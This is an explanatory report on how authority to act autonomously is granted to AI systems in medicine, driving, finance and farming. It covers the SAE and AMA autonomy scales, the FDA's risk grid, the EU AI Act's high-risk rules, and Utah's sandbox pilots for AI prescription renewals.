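# Autonomous AI decision-making in healthcare, transport, finance and farming, and how ready institutions are to govern it

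## What it means for an AI system to decide on its own

An artificial intelligence (AI) system decides on its own when its choice takes effect before any person has approved it. Machines have worked like this for decades in a few closed settings, such as driverless shuttles between airport terminals. Regulators and firms in healthcare, transport, finance and farming now let software make some of the choices that used to need a doctor, a driver, a trader or a tractor operator. "On its own" covers several arrangements, and people who disagree about autonomous AI are often talking about different ones.

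A patient asks to renew a prescription for blood-pressure tablets. In one clinic, software checks the record, finds no problem and recommends a 90-day refill, which a doctor reads and signs. In another clinic, the same software runs the same checks and sends the refill straight to the pharmacy. It could be equally accurate in both places. The first clinic uses the software as decision support, meaning that it recommends and a person decides. The second has given it autonomous authority, which is permission, in law or in practice, to act on its own decision without a person approving it first.

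Capability (whether the system can decide well) is therefore separate from authority (whether it may). *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the oil company ExxonMobil, compares AI systems to workers in ordinary organizations. An employee may be able to do a job and still need a signature first, or may be free to act only within a narrow area. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can choose how much a system does without its user, whatever its ability. A very capable system has little autonomy if it must consult someone before every step, while a mediocre one can run unattended on a simple, well-bounded task.

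According to the review *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of how well a system performs. A poor score is a good reason to refuse a system authority, but a high score is a weaker reason to grant it, because the decision also depends on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it and who would answer for it.

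### Approval, review and operating limits

Under prior approval, a person must agree to each action before it takes effect. Engineers often call this keeping a "human in the loop". Under retrospective review, the action goes ahead and people later check every case or a sample. A doctor who rejects a bad prescription refill beforehand protects the patient who asked for it, whereas finding the error a week later may be too late for that patient and mostly protects future ones.

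A system that acts without prior approval normally has operating limits, the stated conditions (such as places, patients, drugs, sums of money or weather) under which it may act alone. Escalation means passing a case from the system to a responsible person. Designers can also add a hard stop, a condition that forces the system to halt and escalate the case.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the health technology company Doctronic to renew prescriptions by software. The software is limited to renewals of 192 listed drugs and cannot renew controlled substances. Physicians approve every renewal in advance for the first 250 patients, review every renewal afterwards for the next 1,000, and then check 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Nolla Health's acne pilot, also in Utah, follows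 the same order of review, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

An AI system can have a route to deciding on its own well before it does so in practice. About three months after the Doctronic launch, a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, so the software had not yet used any autonomous authority.

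### The driving scale: who must watch the road

The best-known scale of automation comes from SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving features into six levels by how they divide the work between person and machine. The work has three parts: steering and controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there, and taking over when something fails.

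| Level | Steering and speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | System does both | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A person, when the system asks |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System |
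| 5, full automation | System | System | System |

The two most important steps on this scale are from Level 2 to 3 and from Level 3 to 4. At Level 3, the machine takes over watching the road, and the person may look away but must stay ready to respond. If something goes wrong at Level 4, the car must also get itself to a safe stop, for example on the shoulder, even if its passenger is asleep. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, gives a simpler summary in which "you drive, you monitor" up to Level 2, and the system drives while you ride at Levels 4 and 5.

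Levels 4 and 5 differ only in where the car can go. A Level 5 car can drive anywhere a typical human driver reasonably could. Features at Levels 1 to 4 work only within an operational design domain, a set of conditions such as road type, speed, weather and area. The domain resembles operating limits, but the maker sets it, usually to match what the technology can manage. A regulator may permit a smaller area.

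The manufacturer assigns a level according to what it designed the feature to do, so the level is neither a grade nor a license. SAE International concedes that no complete set of tests could verify the assignment. The level also does not change with actual behavior. A person who has fallen asleep in a Level 3 car still counts as the one who must take over, and a prototype designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 during trials in which a test driver must supervise it constantly. The prototype illustrates the difference between capability and authority, because its level describes a car that needs no driver while the rules of the trial still require one.

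### The medical scale: what is left for the physician

The American Medical Association (AMA) has its own scale, written for a different purpose. It is part of Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes American physicians use to report their services for payment. A CPT panel revised the scale in May 2026, and the current text is in *CPT Appendix S*. The scale classifies software by its output and the role that output plays in a patient's care.

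Assistive software presents clinically relevant data without calculating a score or drawing a conclusion, so a physician must interpret it. Augmentative software derives a measure from the data, such as a risk score or an index, but draws no conclusion. Autonomous software derives such measures and interprets them without a physician taking part at the time. Other qualified health professionals can fill the physician's role in all three cases.

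The AMA then divides the autonomous class into three levels:

- At Level I the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician must judge whether to carry it out.
- At Level II an action is pending, and the physician must have a reasonable opportunity to cancel it before it happens, for instance through an alert.
- At Level III the software starts treatment automatically and continues unless a physician steps in. Physicians still have to review how it performs, typically over many interventions.

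The earlier wording, in the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, described Level III as management that a physician must take the initiative to contest. The 2026 text adds a duty of oversight and review, which makes it harder to read Level III as allowing physicians to leave the system unsupervised.

Level I "autonomous" software has no authority to act on its own, because nothing happens until a physician agrees. Actions can take effect without prior approval only at Levels II and III. The classification helps the CPT Editorial Panel describe services consistently, but it does not license anything. The panel had accepted 43 codes under it by June 2026, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

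### Why one scale does not fit four sectors

The two scales are not directly comparable because SAE International classifies cars by how a physical task is divided between person and machine, while the AMA classifies medical software by the kind of conclusion it draws. A Level 2 car steers and brakes by itself at highway speed, but SAE calls this driver support because a person is supervising. The AMAْ classifies Level I medical software as autonomous because it reaches its conclusion unaided, even though it never physically acts on the patient.

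Timing is a further difficulty. Driving is continuous, so it makes sense to ask who is watching, but a prescription refill is a single event that someone can check before or after. The AMA's Level II depends on a pause between decision and effect in which a physician can object. A car about to brake has no such pause, and a trading algorithm may have only a few thousandths of a second. The consequences of stopping also differ. A car can pull over, but a trading program that halts may leave its firm with a half-finished position, and a milking robot that breaks down leaves cows that still need to be milked.

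Even within transport, describing an automated driving feature properly requires both its SAE level and its operating conditions. SAE International acknowledges that its levels combine the machine's role with the conditions in which it performs that role. An airport shuttle on a closed track is at Level 4, yet a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather has a much harder task.

Zheng and colleagues object to single scales for a more general reason. They argue that a scale modeled on SAE's tends to merge what a system can do with what its owner permits, even though permission depends heavily on context. They use two five-step scales instead. Reviewers first rate the system's technical ability, which sets the highest level they can permit. They then choose a permitted level based on the possible harm, whether people can reverse the action and who is accountable, and they lower it if the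 risk is unacceptable. If the risk is too high even with a person directing every task, the organization should not deploy the system as it stands. Reversibility strongly affects the permitted level. For example, owners can undo the changes a coding program saves to a version-controlled archive, but not the commands another program sends to a chemical plant.

The ceiling is the weaker part of the scheme. It restricts a system that only recognizes patterns to the lowest permitted level, in which a person calls it for each task. Yet the authors also accept that a less capable system may have more freedom within a narrow scope, and the airport shuttle suggests that a simple machine can safely run alone if its surroundings are simple enough.

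### Four legal routes to authority

In product approval, a regulator examines a product and clears it for a stated use. Software that analyzes medical scans is the usual example. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most makers had to show that their device was substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Congress has exempted some decision-support software from device regulation if, among other conditions, a professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A developer who removes the professional therefore loses the exemption.

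**A permit to operate** authorizes a company and its service, often in a named area. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, for example, issues permits to companies that run driverless taxis.

*Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a note from the law firm Quarles, explains that most state laws assume a licensed human issues prescriptions. Utah got around this requirement for Doctronic through a regulatory sandbox, which relaxes a rule for one named participant, for a limited time and on conditions. The state's licensing division agreed not to enforce certain professional licensing rules for 12 months, with one possible extension. Either the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy or the company can end the arrangement at any time, and injured patients keep their right to sue. The office stresses that a waiver is not an endorsement of the technology.

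Firms often use AI systems without anyone granting the systems formal authority to decide. When a trading firm lets an algorithm place orders, for example, the firm is responsible for them under existing law, much as it is for orders its staff place.

These routes produce very different amounts of evidence. A product regulator sees a file before the product goes on sale, and Utah receives monthly reports. When a firm simply starts using a system, outsiders may learn little about it until something goes wrong, unless sector rules require records.

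A single system may also need more than one route to legal authority. Utah could suspend its own licensing rules but had no power to waive federal law. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), neither state nor federal law technically lets AI programs handle prescriptions, and the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene. Part of Doctronic's authority therefore depends on the FDA continuing not to intervene, which is less secure than having FDA clearance.

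### What an AI agent adds

Older automation mostly carries out steps that someone set in advance. A standing bank order, for example, pays a fixed sum to a fixed payee. An AI agent takes a series of actions toward a goal and works out at least some of the steps itself. If told to restock a farm's fertilizer, it might find a supplier, choose a quantity and pay.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) makes a similar distinction and suggests that systems running predefined workflows may need minimal oversight, while those acting independently may need stricter testing and monitoring. That is a fair starting point, but a system that follows a fixed rule can also do great damage if it controls something dangerous.

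Whoever grants the authority can no longer list every action in advance and must instead set a goal and boundaries. Zheng and colleagues expect failures at that stage to come more often from badly specified goals and limits than from mistakes in execution. One boundary is the set of tools an agent can use. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs constantly without supervision but can use only a calculator, which makes it highly autonomous but leaves it very little power to do harm.

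Agents also make it harder to tell whether a person has approved an action. Feng and colleagues define a "user" as anyone or anything that issues the original request, which in a system of several agents may be another program. A log could then show that a user approved every payment even though no person saw any of them. Prior approval requires a person, so an institution that relies on it has to check whether the user is one.

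## Choosing which decisions could be handed over

Anyone considering giving an AI system autonomous authority first has to sort individual decisions, because a single answer for a whole sector will be too strict for some decisions and too lax for others. Prescribing, for example, includes both renewing a tablet that a patient has taken for six years and giving the first dose of a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Driving includes trips on both a private loop road and the street outside a school.

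### Six criteria

The obvious criterion is severity, or how bad a wrong answer would be. The worst plausible error can be much worse than the ordinary one, so both need an estimate. Severity also depends on whether anyone can undo the error. A wrong $500 charge that the bank refunds does less damage than a $50 loss that nobody can recover.

People can only undo an error they know about, so it matters how soon they can detect it. A doctor can easily stop a drug that is slowly damaging a patient's kidneys, but that helps little if nobody orders a blood test for a year. Meanwhile, the AI system that chose the drug may be making the same mistake with other patients.

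Whether to hand over a decision also depends on whether it has a right answer that someone can check. An auditor can compare a tax calculation with the rules, but where experts disagree, a reviewer can only report that he or she disagrees with the system's choice.

A decision that comes up thousands of times a week produces evidence quickly, but it also multiplies small errors. Finally, one fault may affect many people at once, which is called a correlated failure. Ten thousand copies of one program can all make the same mistake after an update, whereas ten thousand doctors make different mistakes on different days.

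### The FDA's two axes

The US FDA's discussion paper of August 18, 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is the most developed official attempt at this kind of sorting. It covers devices built on models that produce new text, images or other content. The FDA would rate each function of a device separately, on two axes.

One axis is how independently the function acts. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four positions on it:

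- Non-directive information, such as a risk score for a future cardiovascular event.
- Action-directing information, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
- Action under the supervision of a health professional.
- Fully autonomous action.

The other axis is how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Risk depends on both axes, so autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, reports that even advice can rank high, as with adjusting a patient's background insulin, while advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low.

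A function's position on the grid could depend on its user, since patients may be less able than professionals to spot a wrong output, and generalists less able than specialists. It could also shift during a conversation that starts with general information and drifts toward instructions. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree and notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an output less directive. When software decides whether to escalate, the agency considers both the delayed care caused by missing an emergency and the anxiety and wasted resources caused by sending everyone to hospital.

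Independence matters because it gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake. FDA official Heather Agler (2026), in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, warns that a machine's error may take effect before the user can interrupt it. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. In this comparison independence stands in for probability, but only roughly, because an accurate system working alone may do harm less often than an inaccurate one with a tired supervisor.

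### What the competency approach would test

The FDA is also considering a test for these devices that borrows from the way doctors are examined and licensed. Open-ended software can receive more kinds of input than anyone could test, so the agency would examine a set of abilities instead. It would test the finished device as patients or clinicians will use it, rather than the general-purpose model inside it.

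The first stage is benchmarking, which means standard tests away from patients. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups:

- Three concern safety: recognizing emergencies, staying within the device's scope even when a user tries to manipulate it, and admitting uncertainty.
- Four concern clinical skill: medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation (such as doses adjusted for weight or kidney function) and communication.
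- Two concern consistency, across repeated or reworded questions and across groups of patients.
- One applies only to AI agents. It covers planning, noticing when a tool has failed, and pausing for a human check before an irreversible action.

The second stage, clinical confirmation, could take any of five forms. Developers might run the device on past patients' data, run it alongside real care without letting it affect anyone, test it with actors playing patients, have clinicians judge its answers in real cases, or conduct a prospective study, following patients from the start. The evidence required would increase with the risk, as it does in Utah's prescribing pilots.

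The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells related services, favors the trade because a study before launch captures only one version of a product that will change. Lenz observes that the agency has suggested such trades before but has been reluctant to make them. The six criteria suggest that the trade is reasonable where errors show quickly and someone can reverse them, because monitoring then protects people. Monitoring is a poor substitute for testing if the first sign of a fault is a death.

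The FDA described the paper as a request for comment, so none of it is policy. The agency took responses until October 19, 2026, and left open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency has not set a level of evidence for any region of the grid or matched the grid to its three existing device classes. Formal policy could be months or years away. A hospital can use the two axes for its own sorting, but a developer cannot cite a place on the grid as grounds for approval.

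### The EU's high-risk list

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems mainly by purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies to AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, if listed EU product laws require an outside assessment of that product. The second applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that assessing the creditworthiness of individuals is high-risk.

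Under the draft guidelines, how independently a system acts has little bearing on its risk class. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that keeping a person involved does not remove high-risk status, because it changes neither the system's purpose nor the area in which it is used. On the FDA's grid, by contrast, professional supervision moves a function to a lower position.

Independence matters more for the duty of human oversight in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which requires oversight to match a high-risk system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The article requires prior approval only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance, where two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Even then, the law can exempt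 police and border authorities. The AI Act can therefore allow a high-risk system to act alone, although the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, separately restricts some fully automated decisions.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems put on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

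The same amendment moved machinery into a group of products that the Act mostly does not govern directly. Lawmakers expect to write matching requirements into each sector's laws instead. Cars and farm vehicles were already in that group, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A driverless tractor therefore falls mainly under sector rules, whether the law treats it as a vehicle or a machine.

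### Four decisions compared

The table applies the six criteria to four decisions. The entries are judgments based on the nature of each task, not measured results. The school bus case assumes the usual American rule that drivers must stop while the bus shows its red lights and stop arm, because children may be crossing.

| Criterion | Renewing a blood-pressure drug | Passing a stopped school bus | An agent's card purchase | Driving a tractor near field workers |
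|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Usually mild, sometimes grave (pregnancy, failing kidneys) | A child's death | Money, up to the card's limit | Death or maiming |
| Can anyone undo it? | Often, if caught early | No | Usually, by return or refund | No |
| How soon does an error show? | Weeks or months | At once in a collision, otherwise perhaps never | On delivery or on the statement | At once in a collision, otherwise perhaps never |
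| Can anyone check the right answer? | Largely, if the record is complete | Yes, from video and the traffic code | Price and payee yes, the buyer's wishes only partly | Yes in clear view, less so if crops hide a worker |
| How often does it recur? | Constantly | Rarely for one car, often for a fleet | Constantly | Many hours of driving, few close encounters |
| Could one fault strike many? | Yes, everyone on the same drug | Yes, every car with the same software | Yes, through one bug or one fraudulent seller | Yes, every machine after a bad update |

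The drug renewal is a good candidate, with conditions. Its main weakness is that harm can take a long time to detect, since high blood pressure and early kidney damage may cause no symptoms. A clinic could block automatic renewal for patients who are pregnant or have no recent blood test, and schedule follow-up checks rather than wait for complaints. The card purchase is also a good candidate because the buyer can cap the possible loss in advance with a spending limit and a list of approved sellers.

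The school bus and the tractor would both fall in the highest-risk corner of the FDA's grid if anyone applied it outside medicine, but they call for different treatment. A car that waits too long at a school bus loses a few minutes, whereas passing too early can kill someone. The car can therefore have full authority to stop and none to pass while the bus's signals are on. If it cannot tell whether they are on, it should stay stopped and ask a person.

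An autonomous tractor can stop for people if it detects them, but its cameras may miss a worker crouching between rows. Thousands of hours in empty fields would provide little evidence of how well it detects such a worker. The farmer can instead narrow the decision handed to the tractor by setting operating limits that let it work without an operator only where nobody else is present.

### Where the sorting can go wrong

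The FDA's two axes don't include the number of outputs. Suppose one automated renewal in 10,000 causes serious harm. A clinic handling 2,000 a year might see no case for several years, but a national service handling a million would harm about 100 patients a year. The risk per renewal is the same in both, but the national service needs much stronger evidence and supervision.

An average error rate also doesn't show whether failures are correlated. A system that makes a million purchases a day with an average error rate of 0.1% could make 1,000 scattered mistakes every day, which a refund desk can handle, or none for 999 days and then a million on the next. An institution should therefore estimate how many errors could occur on the worst day as well as the average rate, and limit how many cases a system can complete before someone looks at the results.

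The AI Act instead considers scale when the Commission decides whether to add uses to the high-risk list, which it can do under conditions given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 7*. The Commission must consider how widely people use a system, how autonomously it acts and whether a person can override it. These factors help shape the list, but they do not move a particular system into a higher risk class as its use grows.

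A system's risk class may also depend more on how the provider describes it than on how it is used. Under the EU rules, the provider states the system's intended purpose and assesses it first, under the authorities' supervision. The 2026 amendment takes the same approach to safety components, which must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. This need not create a large loophole. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that AI still qualifies if its failure would endanger people. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, providers can't avoid the high-risk class just by excluding high-risk uses in the small print if their marketing promotes those uses.

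The gap is easier to see in the United States, where commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's purview, MedTech Dive reports, although many people use them for mental health support. Agler notes that an AI sleep coach may need no review if it stays within general wellness. Whoever grants authority should therefore check records of what users actually ask and how the system responds, and reclassify the decision if the use has changed.

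Dividing an AI agent's work into single decisions can hide their combined effect. Each step in restocking a farm's fertilizer may look minor, but together the steps could commit the farm to a year's supply of the wrong product. The FDA asks how chains of related actions should affect its expectations, but has not settled on an answer. It is safer to classify the whole chain by its worst realistic outcome and require approval at the last step that anyone can still reverse.

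The criteria also omit the harm of leaving a decision with people. A patient who cannot get an appointment may run out of tablets, and human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, reports that the FDA asks whether to compare a device with the care patients would otherwise receive, including delayed care or none. That comparison can justify letting a system make a fairly risky decision where doctors are scarce and refusing to let it do so elsewhere.

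## Healthcare: what AI may now diagnose, prescribe and adjust

### Shocks and insulin doses

Medical devices have made some treatment decisions for decades without a doctor approving each one. Implanted defibrillators, which US regulators first approved in 1985, monitor the heartbeat and give a shock when they detect a rhythm likely to kill. The patient may lose consciousness within seconds, so no doctor could approve the shock in time. Portable defibrillators in public places also decide whether a shock is needed, though most need a bystander to press the button that delivers it.

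These defibrillators sometimes mistake a fast but harmless rhythm for a deadly one. In a 2012 trial of 1,500 patients, Arthur Moss and colleagues compared conventional settings with ones that let the device act only at heart rates of at least 200 beats a minute. Limiting the device in this way cut the risk of a first unnecessary treatment by about 79% and the risk of death by about 55%.

Closed-loop insulin pumps make small, frequent decisions about dosage. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and the pump raises or lowers the insulin supply to match. The FDA approved the first such system in 2016. Most are "hybrid" systems, meaning the wearer still has to enter meals into the pump. In a six-month trial with 168 participants, published in 2019, Sue Brown and colleagues found that the share of time glucose was in the target range rose from 61% to 71% for people using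 a closed-loop pump and stayed at 59% for the comparison group. If the sensor signal fails, the pump goes back to a preset rate.

Most of these devices follow fixed control rules and use no machine learning, but they show the conditions under which regulators first allowed devices to make medical decisions autonomously. Each device makes one kind of decision from a measurement it takes itself. An insulin pump's measurements also show within hours whether a dose was wrong, much sooner than anyone would notice that a blood-pressure prescription had been wrongly renewed.

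### Reading images without a specialist

In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first AI system allowed to report a diagnostic result without a specialist reading the image. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes. A clinic worker photographs both eyes, and the software recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months.

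Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system on 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The camera operators had no experience photographing eyes and received four hours of training. A specialist reading center judged the same patients from more detailed images, without seeing the software's answers. Among the 819 patients with complete results, the system caught 87.2% of those with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). Both figures beat the targets set in advance, 85% and 82.5%. The system missed about one case in eight, so the advice to return in a year matters.

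Few clinics at first adopted the autonomous AI eye test for people with diabetes. Tens of millions of Americans have diabetes, and their doctors have had a billing code for this kind of test since 2021, but Kevin Wu and colleagues found only 15,097 claims under that code by June 2023 in a large insurance database. The test can reach people who would otherwise go without an eye exam. Risa Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an AI eye test during a clinic visit or to a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed an eye exam within six months, compared with 22% of the second.

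European regulators have accepted a different division of labor, in which software handles the easy cases and passes the rest to a specialist. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds no abnormality. Louis Plesner and colleagues tested it on the X-rays of 1,529 patients in Denmark. It flagged 99.1% of the abnormal images and could have cleared 28% of the normal ones alone, or 7.8% of all the images. Because of the safety margin, radiologists would still have had to read most of the normal X-rays.

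DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, can discharge patients whose skin lesions it judges benign. In 2025 it received European certification for autonomous use as a device in the highest risk class. That year NICE, the body that advises England's health service on treatments, allowed hospitals to use it for three years while they collect more evidence. Evidence for its use on black and brown skin was limited. The dangerous error for both products is a false all-clear, because the patient goes home and no specialist looks again.

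### How Utah set aside its licensing rules

Utah's pilots go further because they let software order treatment. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (January 6, 2026), the Utah Department of Commerce described the Doctronic pilot as the country's first state-approved program of its kind. The state's sandbox works through what the Utah Code calls "regulatory mitigation agreements". According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, both the office and the agency that regulates the activity must sign each agreement.

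Doctronic and the state signed their agreement in October 2025. The licensing division suspends its licensing rules for these renewals. It also treats the software as meeting several telehealth duties, such as taking a patient's history, as long as the software follows the agreed steps. The division promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on renewals the software handled.

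The last promise matters because every renewal carries a physician's name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says a physician approves each one either directly or "through the protocol" that physicians set for the software. Once prior approval ends, that name will no longer show that the physician reviewed the case.

### From identity check to pharmacy

The signed agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets out the steps of a renewal:

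1. The patient opens a free account and proves his or her identity through an outside verification company.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches.
3. The software looks up the patient in Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it escalates the case to a licensed provider.
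4. It asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms, recent illness and lab tests.
5. It applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician.
6. The renewal goes to the pharmacy, once a physician has approved it if the pilot is still in its first phase.

The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. Patients can ask for a human review at any point. After a limited number of renewals, they must see a clinician, in person or by video. Someone who fails the identity or label check gets only an email address for technical support, which is little help to a patient about to run out of tablets.

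The software cannot start a patient on a drug or change a dose, and the company left injectable drugs and controlled substances off its list. The signed list has 192 entries, but press reports and state documents put the number of permitted drugs at 190, 191 or "nearly 200". Some entries are combinations of drugs, and others are supplements such as vitamin E. The state has since removed two entries, flecainide (a heart-rhythm drug) and a headache remedy containing the sedative butalbital, which leaves 190 if it has added none.

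The software's main weakness is that it can lack important clinical information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, contrasts a full health record with Surescripts, which mostly shows which drugs a patient has collected. A full record might reveal failing kidneys, a new pregnancy or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug. The office still decided against requiring a full record, partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline.

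According to the same memorandum, the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that doctors normally adjust by blood test. The office also proposed extra checks for several drugs that stayed on the list. Patients taking the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, for example, would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, see a physician at about day 90 and need current lab results on file. The office's later summary of contract changes mentions the two removed drugs but not these checks.

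### The first five months

Doctronic's results for its first five months came out in May 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. When that physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

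The software escalated the other 28% to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives complications and the need for new lab work as typical reasons. Physicians agreed with 69% of these escalations and considered the other 31% overly cautious. In every 1,000 requests, these rates would produce the following:

| Outcome | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|
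| Software recommends renewal | 720 |
| First physician agrees | 655 |
| First physician wants more information, second accepts the renewal | 43 |
| Neither physician accepts the renewal as it stands | 22 |
| Software escalates | 280 |
| Physician agrees with the escalation | 193 |
| Physician finds it overly cautious | 87 |

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Neither report gives the number of cases, although Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, and they judged each one on the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient forgot to mention one, the reviewer might miss it too.

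The 97% figure also favors the software, because a second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also send some of the approved renewals to a second physician. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the software about as often as with each other. If so, some of the 9% disagreement reflects ordinary differences between doctors.

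The escalations are more encouraging, because unnecessary caution usually delays patients but rarely injures them. The state welcomed the caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Any such change would make the results so far less reliable for predicting how the software will behave.

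About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tried to misuse the software found possible vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had left most measures of benefit to later phases. It has since begun an independent evaluation.

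### A higher bar, and still no release from review

Utah has made it harder for Doctronic to leave the first phase. Under the original agreement, prior approval would have ended after the first 250 patients, whatever drugs they took. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and only with the office's approval. Renewals of allergy tablets, for example, no longer count toward ending prior approval for blood thinners. The signed list sorts its drugs into nine classes. If these are the groups, Doctronic needs at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions before every group can advance, and rarely used classes could stay under prior approval for years.

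There is no public sign that any Utah pilot has moved beyond full physician review. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic was still in its first phase about seven months after launch. Its term ran until October 2026, and in its published answers the office records no extension and treats any continuation as undecided. The office now says it may grant two extensions, although the signed agreement provides for one. The country's best-known experiment in autonomous prescribing may therefore have reached the end of its first term without issuing any autonomous prescriptions.

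### The later pilots

Utah has authorized four more companies. Two of them, Legion Health and August AI, also renew existing prescriptions. Nolla Health and Expect Fitness run what the state calls care pathways, in which software assesses a patient's condition and recommends treatment for a narrow set of problems.

| Company | What the software may do | Main exclusions | Before the first step up in authority |
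|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew drugs on a list of about 190 | Controlled substances, injectables | 250 prescriptions per medication group |
| Legion Health | Renew maintenance psychiatric drugs | Controlled substances, benzodiazepines, antipsychotics | Over 98% agreement on 250 requests |
| August AI | Renew drugs on its own list | Controlled substances | Benchmarks in its agreement |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose acne and prescribe creams and gels | Oral drugs, patients under 18, pregnancy, severe acne | At least 95% agreement, no missed hard stops |
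| Expect Fitness | Screen symptoms and assign physical therapy exercises | Anything beyond conservative exercise therapy and related care | Direct human oversight at launch |

Legion has a shorter list of drugs than Doctronic and must pass a stricter test. Its software must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. Physicians review the first 250 requests in advance, and Legion then needs more than 99% agreement on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's signed agreement lists physician agreement as a benchmark but gives no figure. Doctronic's 91% would fail the tests for both Legion and Nolla, and its 97% would fail Legion's.

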